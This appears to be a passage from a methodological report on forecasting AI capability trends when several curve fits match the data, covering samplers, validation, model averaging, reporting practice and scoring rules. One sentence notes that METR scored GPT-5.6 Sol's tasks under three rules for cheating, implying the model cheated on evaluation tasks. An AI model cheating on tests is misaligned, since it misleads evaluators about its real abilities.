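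With only the original two estimates, the bootstrap does better by chance, because a quarter of resamples contain 10 twice, and a careful optimiser starting from 19 then goes down to 10. A bootstrap is therefore most likely to hide a rival when the dataset is large enough to look trustworthy. Repeating the multi-start in every resample fixes this, but multiplies the computation by the number of starts.

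### Sampling from the posterior

A Bayesian analysis usually explores the posterior with a Markov chain, a random walk through the parameter values. At each step the program proposes a move and accepts or rejects it by a rule that makes the chain visit each region in proportion to its posterior probability. In the original two-peak example, with a flat prior, a chain easily crosses the shallow dip between the peaks, and a histogram of its values has two humps.

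A chain that takes small steps will practically never cross a deep dip in the likelihood. With 200 estimates of each value, for example, the likelihood at 15 falls to about 10⁻²² of its peak. A more sophisticated sampler doesn't necessarily help. Yao and colleagues cite a result that, for a distribution with two separated peaks, a well-tuned sampler that follows the slope crosses as poorly as a simple random walk.

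Analysts therefore run several chains from widely dispersed starting points and compare them. The standard diagnostic, R̂, is roughly

R̂ = √(1 + variance between chain averages / variance within chains)

A value near 1 means the chains agree. With two chains around 11 and two around 19, each with a standard deviation of about 0.19, R̂ is about 25. Yao and colleagues also calculate R̂ within each chain by comparing the chain's first half with its second. Most chains in their experiments easily got below 1.05 on that test, even in problems where different chains were in different peaks, so a good value for a single chain is only weak evidence about whether a fit has rivals.

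Agreement between chains is better evidence, but it is not proof. If each of four chains is equally likely to start on either side of 15, all four end up in the same peak one time in eight. R̂ is then close to 1 and does not reveal the other peak. Missing a peak is more likely if it attracts only a small share of starting points, or if the analyst starts every chain near the best fit. Yao and colleagues state that no number of runs can rule out an overlooked peak.

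The number of chains in a peak also doesn't measure its probability. Three chains near 19 and one near 11 may reflect only where the chains started, yet pooling the draws from all four would give the peak at 19 a weight of 75%.

Tempering makes the dips shallower by raising the posterior to a power λ between 0 and 1. Chains at low values of λ then pass their positions to chains at higher ones. With 200 estimates of each value and a flat prior, setting λ to 1/200 raises the bottom of the dip back to 78% of the peak height. Yao and colleagues caution that tempering needs careful tuning, becomes much slower as the number of parameters grows and doesn't help when only a narrow passage connects two regions. They report that one version failed on a model of topics in text.

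Other methods move a population of points. Sequential Monte Carlo, which Reuter and de Franca describe, starts from a distribution that is easy to sample and introduces the likelihood gradually. One version places its initial points around the optima found by a multi-start, so it can weigh known peaks against each other but may miss unknown ones. Nested sampling starts with points scattered over the whole prior and repeatedly replaces the least likely point with a more likely one, so groups of points can climb several peaks at once. It can still miss a narrow peak if no point starts nearby. Either method is practical for a trend with three or four parameters, but a model with 33, such as the AI Futures model, requires much more computation and carries a much greater risk of missing a peak.

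### Data with a known answer

A direct way to test the whole procedure is to simulate data from known parameters and see whether the analysis recovers them. The simulated data should match the real data in number of points, spacing and noise.

Simulation also lets the analyst compare each run of the optimiser with the score of the true parameters. Any run that ends with a worse score has missed the best fit. *Identification of dynamic models of microbial communities* applied this test to 200 searches on one simulated community with 10% noise. Only 35 converged, and only 6% of all the runs got close to the score of the true parameters. Some poor runs were stuck at local optima. Others seemed to overfit, scoring better than the true parameters by matching the noise, which can give wrong parameters even when the search works perfectly.

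Analysts can also use simulations to test intervals. When two estimates have Cauchy errors of scale 3 around a known value, exactly half of all simulated pairs produce two peaks in the likelihood. If the optimiser picks a peak at random, the nominal 95% interval from the curvature at that peak contains the true value about 69% of the time overall, and about half the time when there are two peaks. The interval from the 1.92 threshold contains it about 91% of the time. An analyst could use these simulations to choose a stricter threshold.

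An analyst who has already found two rival fits can simulate data from each and fit both formulas to every simulated dataset. If the formula that generated the data scores better only slightly more than half the time, the real data cannot show which formula is right, and a small advantage in score means nothing. But all of these simulations assume that one of the formulas is right, so they cannot show that every formula is wrong.

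### Residuals and predictive checks

Residuals, the gaps between the data and the curve, can reveal a wrong formula. If they are positive at both ends of the range and negative in the middle, the curve has the wrong shape, however small the gaps are. An average gap several times the known measurement noise also means the formula is missing something.

A posterior predictive check extends this idea. The analyst draws parameters from the posterior, simulates a dataset from each draw and checks whether the real data resemble the simulated datasets. The original two estimates pass, because two studies with Cauchy errors of scale 3 would differ by 10 points or more about a third of the time. A set of 200 estimates of exactly 10 and 200 of exactly 20 would fail, because no single growth rate with those errors would produce two tight clusters.

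The failure suggests that the two peaks may instead have arisen because the studies measured different things, and the question of which peak is right may have no answer. Yao and colleagues regard separate peaks as a sign that no single set of parameters generated the data. In one of their simulations, half of 100 points came from a distribution centred on 10 and half from one centred on −10. The posterior for a model with one centre put almost all its probability on the positive peak, which left half the data unexplained. Perfect sampling would not have helped, because the model was wrong and this was its correct posterior.

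Both checks look only at data the model has already used. Two curves that match the past equally well will both pass.

### Holding out the latest data

A forecast needs a test that resembles forecasting. Epoch AI's comparison of eight trend shapes uses such a test, with a series of cut-off dates. For each cut-off, an analyst using this method has to repeat every choice based on the data, such as the formula, the break date and which outliers to remove.

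A test that holds out random points is much easier to pass, because it tests only interpolation. Yao and colleagues also note that when a likelihood has several peaks, removing data can move them, merge them or create new ones, so the fit that the analyst is testing may not exist in the reduced dataset.

For scaling laws, the largest training runs are the equivalent of the latest data. Li and colleagues fitted a law for the best learning rate and batch size to the 12% of training runs that used the least compute, starting the search from 2,048 different points. The searches ended in many separate groups of fits. Some fits with low error on these runs had high error on the runs that used more compute, so the fitting loss was a poor guide to which group to trust.

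The held-out period should be about as long as the forecast. Someone who wants to forecast three years ahead from four years of data can't do this properly, because holding out three years leaves only one, which is too little to fit. A six-month test is still worth running, but it favors curves that are accurate over six months. Several curves usually pass, and one may pass by luck. The test also loses its value if the analyst keeps adjusting the model until it passes.

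### Choosing data that separates rivals

If several fits remain consistent with the data, the next measurement should be one for which they predict different values. If two fits' predictions differ by δ and the measurement has normal errors with standard deviation σ, the measurement will on average raise the log-likelihood of the correct fit relative to the other by δ²/(2σ²). A gap of one standard deviation typically gives odds of only 1.6 to 1 in favor of the correct fit, while a gap of two gives about 7 to 1 and a gap of three about 90 to 1.

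Better measurements sometimes help more than extra ones of the same kind. In the two-peak example, a third study with the same heavy-tailed errors could not make either growth rate more than nine times as likely as the other, whatever it found. If it found 15, the two peaks would merge into one at 15. By contrast, a study with normal errors and a standard deviation of 3 would typically favour whichever of the two rates was correct by about 35 to 1.

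Li and colleagues automate this choice for scaling laws. Their method refits the law from 64 starting points after each new training run, groups the results by forecast and gives each group a weight according to how well it fits. It then splits the uncertainty about the target forecast into two parts:

total variance = average variance within groups + variance between groups

In the two-peak example, the variance within each peak is about 7 (2.65²). The peaks are each 4 points from their average, so the variance between them is 16. An analyst who kept only the peak at 19 would count 7 of the total variance of 23.

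For every run the laboratory could do next, the method estimates how much the result would reduce each of the two parts of the variance. It adds the two reductions and divides by the cost of the run raised to the power 0.4, so a run that costs ten times as much must reduce the variance about 2.5 times as much to get the same score. The laboratory does the run with the highest score and repeats the process. On the largest task, each decision took little more than a second of computing, nearly all of it for refitting.

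Li and colleagues tested this on 65 scaling laws in eight groups of tasks, scoring predictions on held-out larger runs. They spent 10% of the full training budget on six of the tasks and 50% on the other two. Fits to the selected runs had an average R² of 0.79, compared with about 0.71 for fits to all the runs, 0.61 for fits to the most expensive half and 0.32 for fits to the cheapest half. Fitting all the runs did worse than fitting selected ones because none of the formulas is exactly right, and small runs can pull the fit away from the trend at large scale.

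It is less clear how much of this success comes from keeping several fits. A simpler method, which chose runs for the same forecast but considered only the best current fit, came within 0.04 of the full method on every task at the highest budget. The difference was larger for some individual laws, such as a learning-rate law where the average R² was 0.71 with several fits and 0.57 with one. Li and colleagues also removed each part of the variance in turn, and results usually suffered more without the part within groups. So for these laws, uncertainty around each fit seems to be a bigger problem than separate peaks, though separate peaks matter more when there is little data.

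The method chooses runs well only if the law is roughly right. Li and colleagues warn that it may fail if performance changes abruptly beyond the scale of the small runs and the formula does not allow for this. The method also considers only the next run, so it can miss a pair of runs that would be informative together.

The same reasoning applies to a trend over time, although the new measurements have to be of AI models that already exist. For example, testing GPT-4 and other models from 2023 on more benchmarks would help show whether the Epoch Capabilities Index was really almost flat that year.

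## Reporting a forecast when several fits survive

More than one fit often passes the available tests, and the data that would separate them may be years away. The analyst still has to publish a forecast that other people can check and use. For example, *METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories* gives a mean date for time horizons reaching 125 years of July 2032 if ability rises in a straight line and December 2029 if it follows a quadratic, although both trends match past results about equally well.

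### What to publish with the forecast

Readers can judge a forecast only if they know which other forecasts the data allowed. A full report therefore includes:

- the formula, the fitting loss, and every rival formula the analyst tried
- the optimiser, its stopping rule, its starting points and the share of runs that converged
- every optimum within a stated threshold of the best, with enough digits to reproduce the predictions
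- the forecast under each of those optima
- the share of the spread that comes from sampling, from the shape of the curve and from the priors
- the code and the data, including any points the analyst left out.

The analyst should choose the threshold before looking at the forecasts. Otherwise it is easy to tighten it until an awkward rival drops out.

The shape of the trend accounts for roughly three quarters of the variance in the forecast for the 125-year date, if the linear and quadratic trends get equal weight. The 95% interval is 28 months wide under the linear trend and 44 under the quadratic. A normal distribution's 95% interval spans 3.92 standard deviations, so the standard deviations are about 7 and 11 months, and the average variance within the trends is (7² + 11²)/2 = 85. Each mean is 15.5 months from their midpoint, so the variance between the trends is 15.5², or about 240. Estimating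 each trend more precisely would therefore narrow the forecast only a little. The variance within the trends combines sampling noise with the influence of the priors, and separating the two would have required refitting the model with other priors.

METR did something similar for single AI models in its March 2026 review, which has a table of five sources of uncertainty: the choice of tasks, the success curve, the use of public tasks, noise in the task lengths and the lack of more complex models. The table gives a short description of each source and an estimate of how far it could move the horizons, or "unclear" where METR had no estimate. This format is good because readers can see that the published interval covers only the choice of tasks. But the table treats each source separately, so readers cannot see the combined effect of several changes.

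A report should also name anyone who had the power to change it. METR begins its evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol by stating that OpenAI's communications and legal team had to approve the text. METR says that it changed no conclusions as a result, but that OpenAI could legally have blocked conclusions about risk that relied on confidential information.

### What scaling-law papers leave out

Published practice falls well short of that list. The survey *(Mis)Fitting* covered 51 papers on scaling laws for language, images, speech and other fields.

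| What the paper provided | Papers out of 51 |
|---|---|
| A scaling law with numbers | 45 |
| A description of the training setup | 40 |
| Definitions of the variables | 36 |
| A description of the evaluation | 29 |
| A description of the curve fitting | 28 |
| Analysis code | 19 |
| Scores or saved models | 17 |

Of the 51 papers, 23 (45%) did not describe how they fitted their curves. Six of the 51 had no numerical law to fit, so excluding them could lower the share to 17 of 45 (38%). An outsider could have repeated the fit from the original results for at most a third of the papers. Most papers also did not meaningfully check their law, for example by using it to predict larger training runs.

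The survey's experiments show why these details matter. When its authors started a fit to the reconstructed Chinchilla runs at the published constants, the optimiser ended almost where it had started. A search from a grid of 4,500 starting points found a lower fitting loss. A reader who saw only the first result, without its starting point, would have taken it for a successful replication.

*(Mis)Fitting* proposes a checklist with four parts: the formula, the training runs, the data collection and the fitting algorithm. The last part covers the fitting loss, the optimiser and its settings, the starting points, any excluded data and how the researchers tested the law. An honest answer about settings would have included the stopping rule that spoiled the original Chinchilla fit. However, the checklist has no question about other optima or the forecasts they imply, so researchers could complete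 it and still present one of several good fits as the only one. *(Mis)Fitting* also warns that no set of steps guarantees a good fit, and admits in its own sample answers that the only test of its laws was a comparison with earlier ones.

### Four ways to present rival fits

An analyst with several surviving fits can keep them apart or combine them.

| Method | Result for the 125-year horizon | When it misleads |
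|---|---|---|
| Separate scenarios | December 2029 or July 2032, each with its own interval | Readers choose a favourite or assume that all are equally likely |
| Envelope | July 2028 to October 2033 | One extreme rival sets the width, and the middle looks most likely |
| Bayesian model averaging | A mixture weighted by prior belief and past fit | The weights look more objective than they are |
| Stacking | A mixture weighted by predictions of held-out data | The held-out data do not test the long-range forecast |

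The envelope in the table runs from the start of the earlier 95% interval to the end of the later one. It is the simplest summary and requires no weights, but adding another fit can only widen it. The S-curve in the same analysis almost never reaches 125 years, so including it would give an envelope that starts in July 2028 and has no end date.

Averaging the dates is the worst option. The midpoint of July 2032 and December 2029 is about March 2031, but the linear trend's 95% interval begins in June 2031. The quadratic's interval includes March 2031 only in its upper tail. If both distributions are smooth and slightly skewed, with the published means and intervals, an equal mixture of them peaks in mid-2029 and again in mid-2032. March 2031 is close to the lowest point between those peaks, and only about a tenth of the probability lies within six months of it.

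The median of such a mixture is also a poor summary because it depends heavily on the weights. Raising the weight on the quadratic from 40% to 60% moves the median from about January 2032 to October 2030.

Averaging does less harm when the competing fits have overlapping intervals. One example in the post gives equal weight to the quadratic and the power law, using the stricter definition of the 80% horizon. Their mean dates are December 2030 and September 2031, which average to about April 2031. That date is well inside both intervals, so it is a fair summary for someone who has already ruled out the linear trend and the plateau.

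### Why equal fits leave the weights open

Bayesian model averaging gives trend k the weight

w_k = π_k·m_k / Σ π_j·m_j

where π_k is the analyst's prior probability for the trend and m_k is its marginal likelihood, the average probability it assigns to the data over all parameter values that its prior allows. If two trends have the same marginal likelihood, the m's cancel and the weights equal the prior probabilities. The calculation has then added nothing to what the analyst already believed.

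The marginal likelihood also depends on choices that have little to do with the forecast. Suppose the analyst makes the prior for the quadratic's bend ten times wider. If the data determine the bend fairly well, the fitted curve hardly changes, but the marginal likelihood falls about tenfold because most of the allowed values now fit badly. Weights of 50% each would become 9% for the quadratic and 91% for the linear trend.

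Stacking instead chooses the weights that best predict held-out results. Yao and colleagues proposed it for combining posterior chains that had settled in different peaks. For two trends, it finds the w between 0 and 1 that maximises

Σ log(w·p₁(yᵢ) + (1 − w)·p₂(yᵢ))

where p₁ and p₂ are the probabilities that the trends gave to each held-out result yᵢ. This can work very well when each model predicts some results that the other misses. But if p₁ and p₂ are the same for every result, w drops out of the sum and any weight scores equally well. The weight is then non-identifiable, just like the parameters of the fits it was supposed to combine.

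Small differences in score can produce extreme but unreliable weights. The log scores of the four trends in the post differed by at most about 6 points, so weights based on them would favour the best trend over the worst by e⁶, or about 400 to 1. Including older AI models lowers the ratio to about 20 to 1. Neither ratio is a sensible measure of belief about 2030, because the test hardly measured forecasting.

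When several fits match the data equally well, the weights on them have to come from an argument, such as a view on whether longer tasks require new skills. The analyst should publish that argument with the weights. Reporting each fit as a separate scenario is the safest default, because readers with other views can then apply their own weights.

### Lower bounds and several answers

Some results are reported as a lower bound instead of an estimate with an interval, such as METR's "at least 16 hours" for Claude Mythos Preview. A trend fit can use a lower bound directly. In a likelihood, an ordinary measurement contributes the probability density at the measured value, while a lower bound contributes the total probability of all values above the bound. A curve that predicts 20 hours and one that predicts 200 are both consistent with METR's result.

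METR was right to publish a separate estimate for GPT-5.6 Sol under each of the three ways of scoring cheating. The average of the estimates would be more than 117 hours, a figure that doesn't correspond to any of the scoring rules.

The order of the numbers matters too, since many readers remember only the first. For GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, METR gave the range of 75 to 350 minutes first and put the point estimate of 2 hours 42 minutes in brackets after it.

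Another problem with forecasting a date is that the event may never happen, in which case there is no mean date. Reporting probabilities for a few fixed dates avoids this. The table uses the same approximate distributions as before. Its last column gives 20% of the weight to a plateau that never reaches 125 years and splits the rest equally.

| Horizon of 125 years by the end of | Linear | Quadratic | Equal mixture | With a 20% chance of a plateau |
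|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2029 | under 1% | 58% | 29% | 23% |
| 2031 | 18% | 97% | 57% | 46% |
| 2033 | 99% | over 99% | 99% | 79% |

The trends clearly disagree in the first two rows, and a reader can see how much the plateau matters without interpreting an infinite range.

### The complaint about METR's chart

In April 2026, critics accused METR of hiding its uncertainty. The axis on METR's chart cut off the top of the interval for Opus 4.6, which extended to 66 hours, so readers could not see how lopsided the interval was. They also pointed out that the intervals for GPT-4 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet overlapped, even though Claude 3.5 Sonnet was obviously more capable.

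A METR researcher agreed that the intervals were large but thought "egregious" was too strong. Most of the uncertainty comes from the choice of tasks, which all the AI models share, so the differences between models are generally significant. The researcher thought the remedy was probably to present the uncertainty better, and accepted that the true horizon of Opus 4.6 was beyond what the suite could measure accurately.

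This answer is right in principle. If the errors of two AI models have the same standard deviation σ and a correlation ρ, the error in their difference has standard deviation σ√(2(1 − ρ)). That is 1.41σ when the errors are independent but only 0.45σ when the correlation is 0.9. The two models' intervals can therefore overlap a lot even when their order is clear.

How much this helps METR depends on how correlated the models' errors are. In a note on the limits of its method, METR (2026) described the error bars for comparisons as only "a bit smaller", and saw little point in caring whether a model was 10% or 20% ahead of the previous best. METR's bootstrap can't show how large the correlation is, because it resamples the tasks separately for each AI model and so loses the error they share. If METR used the same resampled tasks for both models, it could print an interval for the ratio of their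 horizons beside the chart. Adding an arrow at the top of a cut-off interval would address the other complaint.

### When a plain trend is enough

Too much emphasis on uncertainty also has drawbacks. A planner can do almost nothing with a range from 2028 to never, and a simple central trend may forecast better than a collection of complex alternatives.

METR's record is the best evidence for this view. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) reported that time horizons had doubled about every seven months since 2019, and noted that growth might have sped up in 2024. One of its main authors argues in METR's note that the slope and the forecast of a one-month horizon in 2030 mattered much more than the exact figure for any one AI model. The tasks vary in length by a factor of roughly 10,000, so even errors that grow with task length would hardly change the doubling time.

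In January 2026, METR described growth during 2025 as consistent with the historical trend. According to the author's note from the same month, horizons had grown about sixfold in the nine months since the paper. A seven-month doubling time gives only a factor of 2.4 over that period. Starting from Claude 3.7 Sonnet's horizon of about an hour, that rate predicts nearly two and a half hours for Claude Opus 4.5. The prediction was still inside Opus 4.5's wide interval, but the rate was too slow for Opus 4.6.

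The plain exponential gave better forecasts than the single S-curve, but anyone using the exponential would still have needed a range of doubling times.

A wide range also matters less once the analyst connects it to a decision. The linear, quadratic and power-law trends give dates years apart for a 125-year horizon, but their 95% intervals for a one-month horizon all fall between March 2027 and May 2029. A government that needs two years to prepare for systems with a one-month horizon would have to start by May 2027 under any of these trends. Only a plateau would make the preparation unnecessary, so the government can weigh the chance of a plateau against the cost of preparing.

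RAND's *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* recommends this approach, comparing forecasts to the contingencies that defence planners prepare for without first agreeing on how likely they are. It also recommends triggers for reviewing a plan, such as AI systems completing several-week software projects on their own or automating more than half of AI research. The AI 2027 modellers defend their work in similar terms in *Response to titotal’s critique of our AI 2027 timelines model*, comparing it to war games about an invasion of Taiwan, which can leave people better prepared even if no war follows the script.

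Such scenarios can be useful without being accurate, so their usefulness is not evidence that they are accurate. Anyone who attaches dates or probabilities to them should let others score those forecasts against what happens.

### Writing a forecast that others can score

The forecast "Time horizons will probably reach 125 years in the early 2030s" cannot be scored, because it includes no numerical probability and no way to measure the result. A better version specifies the quantity, the date, the probability and the organisation whose measurement will count. For METR's horizons, it also has to specify the success rate, the task suite and how cheating is treated, since each can change the result. It should also specify how the forecast will be scored if METR publishes no figure or only a lower bound.

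No existing suite can measure a horizon of 125 years, so an analyst who forecasts one should also report what the same trend predicts for earlier dates. For example, the predictions of the linear and quadratic trends already differ more than fivefold by December 2027.

Outsiders can sometimes make a vague forecast easier to test. In *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?*, the AI safety research group Redwood Research turned Anthropic's loosely worded prediction into a set of capabilities, including the automation of most remote white-collar work. It proposed to count the prediction as clearly false if AI systems obviously seemed capable of none of them by the start of July 2027. People could still disagree about what counts as obvious.

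Probabilities are easier to score. Redwood Research's *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (2025) lowered the author's probability of fully automated AI research by the start of 2029 from about 25% to about 15%. The Brier score for such a forecast is the squared difference between the probability and the outcome (1 if the event happens, 0 if not), so a lower score is better.

| Forecast | Score if it happens | Score if it does not |
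|---|---|---|
| 25% | 0.56 | 0.06 |
| 15% | 0.72 | 0.02 |

A single outcome is weak evidence about which forecast was more reasonable. Distinguishing a 15% event rate from a 25% rate would take about a hundred independent forecasts of this kind.

### Scoring intervals that are too narrow or too wide

A scoring rule is proper if forecasters get their best expected score by reporting what they really believe. The Brier score is proper, and the interval score does the same job for ranges. For a 95% interval from l to u and an outcome y, it is

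(u − l) + 40 × (the distance from y to the interval, if y is outside)

The factor of 40 is 2/0.05, where 0.05 is the probability assigned to outcomes outside the interval. A wide interval always incurs a penalty for its width, while a narrow one incurs little penalty unless the outcome falls outside it. The table scores four intervals for the 125-year date, in months. The interval for the mixture is approximate, and the last row is a deliberately vague forecast.

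| Interval | If December 2029 | If March 2031 | If July 2032 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear, June 2031 to October 2033 | 748 | 148 | 28 |
| Quadratic, July 2028 to March 2032 | 44 | 44 | 204 |
| Equal mixture, September 2028 to August 2033 | 59 | 59 | 59 |
| January 2027 to January 2057 | 360 | 360 | 360 |

If December 2029 and July 2032 were equally likely, the average scores would be 388 for the linear interval, 124 for the quadratic, 59 for the mixture and 360 for the vague range. Reporting only the linear trend would be slightly worse than giving a range of thirty years. When the linear trend is right, the mixture's score is 31 months higher than the linear interval's, which is small compared with the largest penalty, which the mixture avoids.

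The same rule shows how wide an interval should be. Suppose a forecaster's errors follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 12 months. The correct 95% interval is 47 months wide and has an expected score of 56. Halving the width raises the expected score to 107 and doubling it raises the score to 94, so the rule penalizes excessive caution almost as heavily as overconfidence.

The interval score gives no credit for recognising that March 2031 is unlikely, because a single interval has to include the gap between the peaks. Forecasters with a two-peaked result can instead assign a probability to each half-year and use the logarithm of the probability they gave to the correct one as their score. This rule is also proper, and it rewards them for putting less probability in the gap.

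Counting how often intervals contain the outcome is a simpler check, but a forecaster can pass it by making every interval very wide. It also requires many resolved forecasts, which RAND's researchers say the field lacks. If 95% intervals are correct and their errors are independent, three or more of ten outcomes will fall outside them only about 1% of the time. But ten forecasts from one trend tend to be right or wrong together, so they may provide little more evidence than one forecast would.
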